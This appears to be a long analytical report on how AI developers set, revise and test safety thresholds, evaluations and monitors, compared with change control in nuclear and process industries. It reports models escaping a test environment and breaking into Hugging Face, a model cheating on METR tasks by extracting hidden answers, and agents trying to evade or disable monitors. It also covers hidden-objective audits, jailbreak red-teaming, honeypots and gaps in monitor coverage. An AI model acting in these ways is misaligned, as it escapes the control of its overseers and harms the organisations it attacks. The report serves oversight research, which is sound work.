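OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its safety framework required, and so had broken California's AI safety law. OpenAI replied that the framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in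 conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. Fortune reports that OpenAI also admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

The framework gives some support to both sides. The disputed phrase is in the column describing risks, where OpenAI warns that an autonomous model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of all other risks. The neighbouring column, which lists the required safeguards, does not include the condition. This favours the Midas Project, as does a later table that lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a model is safe from misalignment. On that reading, OpenAI still had to write a report on its safeguards, but could have argued in it that the model lacked autonomy.

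OpenAI can point to the framework's entry on long-range autonomy. The entry's proposed response is a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with this autonomy also reaches High in any Tracked Category. If High cyber capability alone already required such safeguards, the entry would add nothing for cyber, though it would still matter for biology.

The Midas Project's reading fits the list of requirements better, while OpenAI's fits the stated reason for them. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI has to show that autonomy is absent before relying on its absence, whereas under OpenAI's, the requirement applies only once someone has found autonomy. OpenAI announced its reading together with the first model that benefited from it. This does not prove bad faith, since ambiguities often come to light only when a real case arises, but outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had clarified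 the rule or made an exception.

### When an added condition is hard to measure

OpenAI interprets long-range autonomy as an added condition. In the earlier example of 10,000 checks, requiring even a second test as good as the first reduced detection from 95 to about 90 per cent. A poor second test reduces it further, and the size of the drop depends heavily on how people treat unclear results.

Suppose that the cyber evaluation detects 95 per cent of models with High cyber capability. A separate autonomy assessment gives a clear yes for 40 per cent of models that have long-range autonomy, a clear no for 10 per cent and an unclear result for 50 per cent. For models without long-range autonomy, the figures are 5 per cent yes, 45 per cent no and 50 per cent unclear. Suppose also that the errors in the two assessments are independent.

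| Rule for requiring misalignment safeguards | Detected, per 100 models with both abilities | False alarms, per 100 models with cyber capability only |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability alone | 95 | 95 |
| Autonomy also required, unclear counts as present | 86 | 52 |
| Autonomy also required, unclear counts as absent | 38 | 5 |

In this example, which uses invented figures, the condition itself eliminates only 9 detections. Counting unclear results as absent eliminates another 48, but it also removes most of the false alarms, so a developer who looked only at the alarms would consider it very successful.

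OpenAI had reason to expect unclear results. It placed long-range autonomy among its Research Categories, which it says either need more work before they can be measured rigorously or matter mainly because they could weaken other safeguards. A single round of testing also gives only a lower bound on ability, so errors in an autonomy test will tend to make a model look less autonomous than it is and keep the alarm from triggering.

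The meaning of the condition, long-range autonomy, was also open to argument. The framework defines it as enough independent action to carry out, for example, a whole cyberattack, including deceiving people where necessary. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on long-running tasks that involve research and complex execution. That does not contradict the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because the framework's definition is more demanding. But the framework does not specify how many hours or steps of independent work would meet the definition, so OpenAI had to decide where the threshold lay between a long coding task and a whole attack.

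The American earthquake rule also has an added condition, but it normally counts a missing recording as exceeding the limit. The same default would suit autonomy. OpenAI already follows it for cyber capability. In August 2026 it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level, so it paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI compared the pause to steps it took in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

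### The Hugging Face incident as a known positive

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI at first said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's report of 26 August attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol and that the company did not plan to release.

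The models reportedly worked independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said that this clearly amounted to long-range autonomy and asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. His inference about the July models is persuasive, because they carried out the kind of attack that OpenAI uses to define the term. It does not settle the February dispute, since GPT-5.3-Codex was an earlier model and may have lacked the ability. But the two events were only five months apart, which shows how quickly an assessment of this condition can go out of date.

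Critics also argued that the July models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the incident looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that OpenAI had to explain how the threshold works if this did not cross it. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

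1. Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical systems.
2. Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets from start to finish.

One incident can hardly satisfy the first condition, which requires many systems. Johnson himself noted that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. The second condition fits better because the models pursued an attack on a real company without human guidance. Whether it applies depends on how new the strategy was, how well protected Hugging Face was, and how general a goal the models had been given. When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI did not answer directly and said it was conducting a review.

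OpenAI's later treatment of Astra suggests that it does not read the first condition literally. OpenAI built a benchmark from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws, since Astra might have seen older ones in training. Astra also found two unknown flaws during that test. In work led by experts, it broke through the protections of a browser and an operating system. OpenAI concluded from this that Astra was Critical. A browser and an operating system are arguably not "many" systems, but it was sensible not to wait for more. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it has not given the July models that designation. Critics can fairly ask whether it would have done so if it had tested them in the same way.

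Whether the framework missed a hazard in July depends on which hazard is meant. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Nothing reported about the incident comes near that. If severe harm is the hazard, it was not an error that the Critical threshold did not trigger. But the High row of the table lists a second danger, a model that can get past sandboxing or monitoring, and the incident is a known positive for that danger.

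It might not have triggered the misalignment safeguards on either reading of the table. OpenAI requires them for large-scale internal deployment, but the research model was taking part in an evaluation. OpenAI later described testing as part of the research stage, separate from internal deployment, in which employees use a model for practical work. The framework does allow OpenAI to assess a model during development if it expects severe risks there. Still, this looks like an exclusion of the kind seen at Guam, because the requirement did not quite extend to the setting where the hazard appeared. OpenAI has said that gaps in its monitoring also contributed.

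The incident exposed another limit of capability thresholds, because they measure what a model can do and not what it tends to do. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and watched whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra is therefore the more dangerous model by the cyber threshold but the safer one by this test. Both results can be right, and a developer needs both, but zero attempts is reassuring only if there were enough tests. After 30 tests without an attempt, for example, the true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

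### A rewrite still to come

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would change its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, and to better reflect future models and the settings in which they work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* adds that most of the framework dates from 2023 and that models were now reaching levels that had been only hypothetical. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

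OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but no new framework seems to have appeared by the beginning of December. When OpenAI designated Astra on 1 September, it quoted the same two conditions and linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, is not the expected update, since OpenAI (2026) said on publishing it that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

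In the meantime, OpenAI has changed its practice and now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also monitors all other tool use. The rule depends on the model's general capability and access to tools, not on long-range autonomy, which is much harder for staff to check. A weaker model that was unusually good at hacking might fall below the capability threshold, but OpenAI also requires its strictest security for all cyber-related work.

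In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It also described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By then OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools. These measures would probably have covered the July models, however autonomous people judged them to be.

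For now, though, the new practice exists mainly in blog posts, and the framework still contains the ambiguous table. The table also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of this training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August, when new safety requirements were in place. It may well have met the condition, but outsiders can't check because there is no published Critical standard to compare Astra's safeguards with.

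OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a different kind of threshold. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. To pass the first one, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. The proposed indicator is perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

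perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower.

Perplexity is a single number that a developer can calculate early in training, before anyone tests what the model can do with tools. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in how well they plan an attack. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. If a model had to cross the limits on both perplexity and the other evaluations, the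 proposal would repeat the problem of the autonomy condition. If crossing either limit were enough, the other evaluations could detect dangerous models that perplexity misses, but there would be more false alarms.

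## Testing AI metrics and monitors against known cases

No AI model has caused the kind of catastrophe that safety frameworks describe, so developers must test detection on substitutes. They can train a flaw into a model and see whether auditors find it, have attackers try to break a safeguard, or recreate a real but less serious incident. They can also score the same results by different rules to learn how much the verdict depends on the scoring.

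### Models with a planted flaw

In a planted-trait audit, the AI counterpart of a seeded fault, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and auditors try to find it. The auditors are not told what the trait is, because they could otherwise read it into almost any odd answer. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, a red team trained a model to pursue a hidden, misaligned objective and kept the details strictly secret from four auditing teams. The teams examined the model's training data, its behaviour in conversation and, with interpretability tools, its internal activity. Three of the four found the objective.

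Anthropic then gave this kind of work to AI agents. One of them held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. With only ten cases, the 95 per cent interval for its true detection rate runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw. If the agent never raises a false alarm, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 3 per cent at a detection rate of 70 per cent, but only to about 7 per cent at a rate of 35 per cent.

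*AuditBench* (February 2026) offers a larger set of targets, 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigator agent talks to a model over many turns and then tries to name its behaviour. The researchers gave the agent different tools, some black-box (using only the model's inputs and outputs) and some white-box (examining its internals). Agents did best with black-box tools that came with software to organise the questioning. That result may not hold for a model that conceals its behaviour more thoroughly, where white-box tools should help most.

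Such a collection is mainly useful for comparing audit methods. A developer replacing one method with another can run both on the same 56 models and study the ones that only the old method solved. Outsiders can do this too, because the researchers released the models and the training data. But the 56 models share 14 behaviours, so they are not 56 separate known positives. If an auditor solved every one, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 5 per cent counting models and about 19 per cent counting behaviours. Every model in the set also has a planted trait, so an auditor that reports a harmful objective in every model would look excellent. To measure the false-alarm rate, a developer has to add models with no planted trait.

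Planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant one distinct behaviour through targeted training, and the auditor knows there is something to find. A flaw that develops by accident over months of ordinary training might appear only in circumstances that nobody thought to try. Anthropic's agent did, however, find behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency for some conversations to drift into a state the company called "spiritual bliss". Its detection rate for natural traits is still unknown, because nobody knows how many others were there.

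In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of testing its alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave, on intentionally misaligned models. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company retired the goal in October after doing some of these tests, but fewer than it had intended. The same entry describes a second check, which reviewed samples of training data for conflicts with the company's published principles for Claude. This review found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely.

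That decision may be right. But when a check finds nothing new, either the data is clean or the check missed a problem, and Anthropic reports no trial with deliberately bad data that would show which. Adding a few dozen such examples to a sample would take little work.

### One set of results, three time horizons

An evaluation can also go wrong after the model finishes a task, when someone decides what counts as a success. METR (2026) met this problem in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended.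 In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. If a safety framework had set a threshold of 50 hours, the alarm would not have gone off under METR's standard rule but would have under the other two. The Decoder points out that Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol was either somewhat behind it or far ahead, depending on the rule.

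In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent (three out of six) if the evaluators leave out the four tasks. This choice affects the time horizon even more, because METR fits a curve to success on tasks of different lengths and has few long tasks to fix the curve's upper end. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite are designed to last 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row.

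Each of the three rules has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody tested, while counting it as success credits the model with a skill it did not use. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability should therefore treat the standard figure as a low estimate or, better, close the loophole and run the task again. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might also help.

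Cheating is also a warning sign of a different hazard, because a model that breaks the rules of a test to reach its goal may do the same with a company's systems. The standard rule lowers the capability score for cheating, so the model that cheats most can look the least capable. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the cheating rate as a separate result with its own threshold.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible but rests partly on OpenAI's own numbers. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation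 as formal oversight.

The scoring rule produced the difference between 11 and 270 hours, without any change to the threshold. Because a scoring rule is part of the criterion, the criterion's owner should set it before the test and treat any later change as a revision. Also publishing the result under the rejected rules, as METR did, lets readers see whether the choice of rule determined the verdict.

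### Refusal rates and detection rates

The next case is closer to an ordinary alarm revision. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen requests and answers for dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm. A jailbreak is an input that gets a protected model to give help it should refuse, so each one is a missed detection.

Anthropic tested its 2025 classifier system with automated jailbreak attempts. Without the classifiers, 86 per cent of the attempts succeeded, and with them 4.4 per cent did. The system needed a lot of compute, however, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needs less and refuses less often. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

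| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, as a share of production traffic | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | About 23% | About 1% |
| Test of detection | 4.4% of automated jailbreak attempts succeeded | In over 1,700 hours of attacks, none got full answers to all eight target questions |

Per million requests, refusals would fall from 3,800 to 500. This is a large improvement for customers, but its exact size is uncertain because the sources describe the 2025 figure differently. Anthropic's article on the new system describes it as an increase in refusals on harmless requests, while the technical literature gives it as the refusal rate on all production traffic. If it was an increase, the total rate in 2025 was higher than 0.38 per cent, and the two figures in the table do not measure the same thing. Production traffic also contains a few dangerous requests, so some of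 the refusals are correct. The refusal rate measures only how often the classifier refuses requests, so a classifier that no longer caught anything dangerous could also have a very low rate.

The last row of the table is therefore the important one, but its two results come from different tests. The 2025 figure is a share of attempts. The 2026 result concerns universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many questions. The definition is strict, so an attack that got full answers to seven of the eight questions would still count as unsuccessful. The result is good evidence that universal attacks have become difficult, but it does not mean that the system detects 100 per cent of attacks. The designers studied attacks that had beaten the old system and report that the new one is more robust, which makes a loss of detection unlikely. Measuring any gain would require the success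 rate of the same attacks against both systems.

In the two-stage design, the stronger classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe flags, so the whole system can catch no more than the probe does. Designers can limit the resulting misses by setting the probe to trigger easily and letting the second stage remove most of the false alarms. They should measure the probe's misses separately to check that this has worked.

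Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes another Anthropic monitor, called self-assessment, in which Claude judges a conversation for safety right after answering. On Claude Fable 5, the system identified 78 per cent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

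These figures are more useful than a refusal rate alone, but the first is a detection rate only if the expensive classifier is always right. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of harmful conversations and self-assessment catches none of the rest. The true detection rate would then be about 62 per cent (0.78 × 0.80). To find the harmful conversations that both systems miss, people would have to read a random sample of the conversations that neither had flagged.

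A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would also be far too high for a system that blocks users, such as a weapons classifier that refuses requests. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 conversations would produce about 78 correct flags and 999 false ones. Self-assessment only marks conversations for later investigation, so its false flags take up reviewers' time but don't interrupt users.

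Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Testers should therefore also run a revised classifier on whole conversations, even if it does well on single prompts.

### Automated attackers and bug bounties

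The strength of a safeguard test depends on who is attacking. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all the participants combined. It compared its automated system, Anvil, with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. Both used the same 8 questions against 3 generations of Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers, giving 24 question-classifier pairs. Anvil's best result was more serious than the best human result in 23 pairs and equal in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, and the bounties took weeks or months.

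Anthropic judged the contest itself, and the 24 pairs are not independent trials because they were built from only 8 questions. Anvil's margin is still wide enough to be convincing. The result also changes how to read the earlier bounties. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reports that testers in one of them spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three more. Anvil later did better than the bounty hunters on nearly every pair, so their failures partly reflected their own limits and not just the strength of the classifiers.

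Human testers were still needed alongside the automated system, Anvil. Researchers sampled attacks from both and had Claude sort them into 54 types of strategy. Humans and Anvil both used 30 of these, humans alone used 18, and Anvil alone used 6. If Anthropic relied only on Anvil, it could miss a third of the known types, although the types only humans used were less effective on average.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many types neither side found, using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Anvil used 30 of the 48 types that humans used, or 62.5 per cent. If its total of 36 is the same share of all the types that exist, there are about 58 (36 ÷ 0.625), of which about 4 are still unknown. This calculation assumes that the two sides find types independently. Some strategies are probably easy for both to find, so the number of unknown types is likely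 to be higher.

The scoring rule also affected the result in a separate test of cyber safeguards. Outside experts attempted 22 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic reviewed the records and accepted only 2, because its definition required the protected model to complete every step itself. The success rate was 50 per cent by the experts' count and 9 per cent by Anthropic's. Anthropic's definition suits the question of whether its safeguard held, but a reader who wants to know whether a determined attacker would have reached the goal also needs the higher figure.

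Two features of Anvil could mislead testers comparing an old safeguard with a revised one. Its attacks succeed more often when it uses a stronger Claude model, so a better classifier may look worse if it is tested against a newer attacker. The attacking model's own safeguards, if left on, also block 97 per cent of its sessions. A tester who overlooked that setting would see very few successful attacks and might credit the target for stopping them. Before trusting a low score, testers should run the same attacker against an unprotected model, where it should succeed.

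Anthropic also used Anvil on safeguards that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. This hazard is much less serious than a weapon, but the company measured it using fixed attacks, an attacker that adapts, and attempts in real traffic.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the safeguard missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
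| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The second and third measures give the number of requests after which half of Anvil's sessions had extracted a substantial amount of reasoning. All the results improved, but by very different amounts. The miss rate on fixed attacks fell by a factor of nearly 80, while Anvil needed only three to three and a half times as many requests and the success rate in real traffic on Opus 5 fell by slightly more than half. Anthropic made other improvements at the same time and does not credit the whole fall in the real-traffic success rate to this work. Replaying old attacks made the safeguard look far more improved than the other tests did. Unlike a failing bearing, an attacker adapts after engineers adjust the monitor, so a revised safeguard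 needs a test with an attacker that can respond to it.

### Tests built from incidents

When a model misbehaves in real use and does limited damage, the developer gains a real case that its evaluations and monitors should detect. In July 2026, a limited group at OpenAI was using a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports new kinds of failure during this use that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It also improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

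The Hugging Face breach was a more serious case, and OpenAI used it to build the test that GPT-5.6 Sol often failed and Astra never did. Such a test, called a honeypot, gives a model a tempting chance to go out of bounds where it can do no harm. Basing a honeypot on a real incident avoids one weakness of planted traits, because the temptation is known to have worked on a model that nobody had trained to misbehave.

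A fall in such behaviour is stronger evidence of a real change when it is measured over more runs. Suppose one version of a model goes out of bounds in 5 per cent of runs and the next version in 1 per cent. With 100 runs of each, that is 5 cases against 1, and if both versions had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a fall at least that large about one time in ten. With 500 runs of each, it is 25 cases against 5, and chance would almost never produce so large a fall.

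Training on an incident also spoils it as a test, like any known positive that designers have already used. OpenAI used the same July failures to write evaluations and to improve the model. It could keep some incidents for testing only, but there are so few serious ones that leaving any out of training would be a real loss. Variations written by outsiders may be the best available substitute.

Developers can use incidents to test monitors as well as models. Business Standard reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described tests of its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors. A recording shows when the incident began, so engineers can measure whether the monitor raised the alarm and how long it took. Simulated incidents that the monitor's designers have not seen are a harder and more useful test.

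### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural tests are reliable only if the model behaves as it would in real use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that being in a test leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, although the observation does not prove that the model acted differently for that reason.

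In the honeypot example, the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent if the new version had become five times better behaved. It would fall by the same amount if the new version behaved exactly as before in real use but recognised four tests in five and kept within bounds in those (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). More runs would not distinguish the two cases, because they would only measure the 1 per cent more precisely.

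Developers can compare a honeypot test's results with real use. If monitors find the behaviour in 5 per cent of similar internal tasks and the honeypot finds it in 1 per cent, the test is misleading. This comparison needs a working monitor and access to internal records. METR similarly considers it impossible to establish in a traditional evaluation before release whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring, since evaluators would need deep access to the developer's systems.

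METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. The inference is reasonable for faults that are equally visible, but weaker for a model that hides them well. METR recognised this and said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to escape detection.

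If a monitor flags less misbehaviour after a change in training, the model may be misbehaving less or the monitor may be missing more, just as fewer alarms after a threshold change may mean fewer hazards or more missed ones. Replaying recorded misbehaviour through the monitor removes part of this doubt, because recorded behaviour cannot change in response to a test. If the monitor still catches the old cases at the old rate, the developer knows that it has not deteriorated, but the new model may still misbehave in ways that the recordings do not contain.

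### Monitors that are not running

A monitor that passes every test can still miss a hazard if nobody has connected it. In July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the main training runs of its frontier models. It considered these the riskiest because they combined strong abilities with access to tools and networks. It had not monitored every run that used tools. A plan that ranks models by expected importance will tend to leave out a research prototype like the one behind most of the July attack.

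The two safeguards failed together because OpenAI used its estimate of a model's capability to decide whether to monitor it. When the estimate was too low, the model went without the monitoring that could have exposed the mistake. The company's new rule, which starts at the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, covers far more but still depends on such an estimate. It would be safer to monitor a new prototype from its first run and stop monitoring only after an evaluation has shown that the model is below the limit.

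Where the new system runs, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the small piece of text a model produces at each step) and pass possible problems to automated investigators that are more expensive to run. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Together these steps could take an hour, which would have been soon enough for the models in July, which reportedly worked for days, but perhaps not for a faster attack.

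Extending a monitor's coverage can catch more hazards than improving its detector. Suppose a monitor covers 80 per cent of runs and catches 95 per cent of the hazards in them. If hazards are spread evenly across runs, it catches 76 per cent of all hazards. Raising its detection rate to 99 per cent would increase this to 79 per cent, while covering every run would increase it to 95 per cent. Hazards may not be spread evenly, however. Constantin notes that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, so in 2026 testing was one of the activities that most needed monitoring.

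Developers can test coverage without waiting for an incident. Staff can compare the list of all running jobs, taken from the system that allocates computing power, with the list of jobs sending data to the monitor. They can also insert a harmless, clearly labelled test event into randomly chosen runs, including small and experimental ones, and check that an alert arrives. The test event would expose a job that appears on both lists but whose data never reaches the detector.

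Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes central records of all the company's critical AI development activities, which AI would search for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people or models. What the records cover will depend largely on how staff decide which activities are critical. Before July, OpenAI might well not have classed as critical a research prototype that it never meant to release.

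## Approving a revision and keeping it under test

Tests on known cases protect people only if somebody has to run them before a revision takes effect and repeat them afterwards. No rule at Guam required either step, so technicians could switch off most of the altitude warning without giving a written reason. Nuclear plants and chemical works have formal procedures for such changes. AI developers have begun to write their own procedures, and some laws now require them.

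### Nuclear changes that need prior approval

Each American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would withstand a list of accidents. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, allows the owner to make some changes to what the report describes without asking the NRC first. As revised in 1999, the rule requires the owner to apply for a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

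- increase, by more than a minimal amount, the frequency of an accident in the report or the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions;
- make the consequences of such an accident or malfunction more than minimally worse;
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel;
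- depart from the methods of calculation on which the safety analysis rests.

The owner must also apply if the change would alter the plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence. The specifications usually limit the settings of automatic trips, so the owner can't relax those limits without approval.

A trip that fails to activate during a real hazard has malfunctioned, so a sound evaluation has to consider missed detections, even though the rule does not require a detection rate. Under industry guidance endorsed by the NRC, an increase in the likelihood of a malfunction is more than minimal if the likelihood more than doubles. In the example of 10,000 checks, revision A raises the share of missed hazards from 5 to 30 per cent, so it would need approval. Requiring a second, equally good test raises the share to 9.75 per cent, just under double, so that change might not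 need approval. In practice, owners rarely know these rates exactly and often rely on engineering judgement.

An owner who decides that a change needs no amendment must keep a written evaluation explaining why, and must send the NRC a summary at least every two years. An unsafe change could therefore be in force for many months before the NRC learns of it, unless an inspector reads the file. The technical specifications also require regular tests and calibrations of safety instruments. These check whether an instrument follows its settings, but not whether those settings are right for detecting the hazard. Nine Mile Point's oscillation monitor had approved settings, but it counted a real oscillation too slowly.

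### Alarm management in the process industries

Refineries, chemical plants and pipelines can follow the American standard ISA-18.2 or its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Both cover an alarm from its first justification to its removal. Before adding an alarm, a team records its likely cause, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it, so anyone who later wants to remove the alarm can look up what it was protecting.

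The standards also distinguish several ways of silencing an alarm. Operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time, after which it returns. Maintenance staff can take an alarm out of service with authorisation. Engineers can program the system to suppress an alarm when it has no meaning, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off. The ring at Guam was a programmed suppression, the most dangerous kind to get wrong because it does not expire and operators may not notice it. ISA-18.2 sets a target of zero alarms suppressed outside approved methods.

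Before changing an alarm, staff must review the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety and who must authorise it. They then update the alarm's record and train the operators. The standards also call for periodic testing, but leave the plant to decide which alarms to test and how often. Technicians commonly feed in a false reading and check that the alarm sounds. At Guam, simulating an aircraft flying low near the airport would have revealed that the warning was suppressed. At Nine Mile Point, the alarm might have passed a test that used a smooth artificial oscillation, because the problem came from noise in the real signal. Periodic tests therefore need to use realistic known positives, which the standards do not specifically require.

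### Who can change an AI threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down how they change their rules. The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The Safety Advisory Group, executives, or the heads of certain safety, security and legal functions |
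| Who decides | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The legal department runs the process and presents material changes to a board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board "for oversight" |
| When the public learns of it | On or before the day it takes effect | Within 30 days after a material change |
| What the company must publish | The new text and the differences from the old one | The changes and the reasons for them |
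| Regular review | Outside review of procedural compliance, about once a year | Assessment of the framework's adequacy, at least every 12 months |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic has a clearer approval step than OpenAI and gives earlier notice of changes. Under OpenAI's procedure, outsiders could believe for a month that an old threshold still applied. But OpenAI promises to explain material changes and to review each year whether the framework itself is adequate. Anthropic usually explains its changes too, though its policy requires only a record of the differences. Anthropic's annual outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, so a badly chosen threshold could pass.

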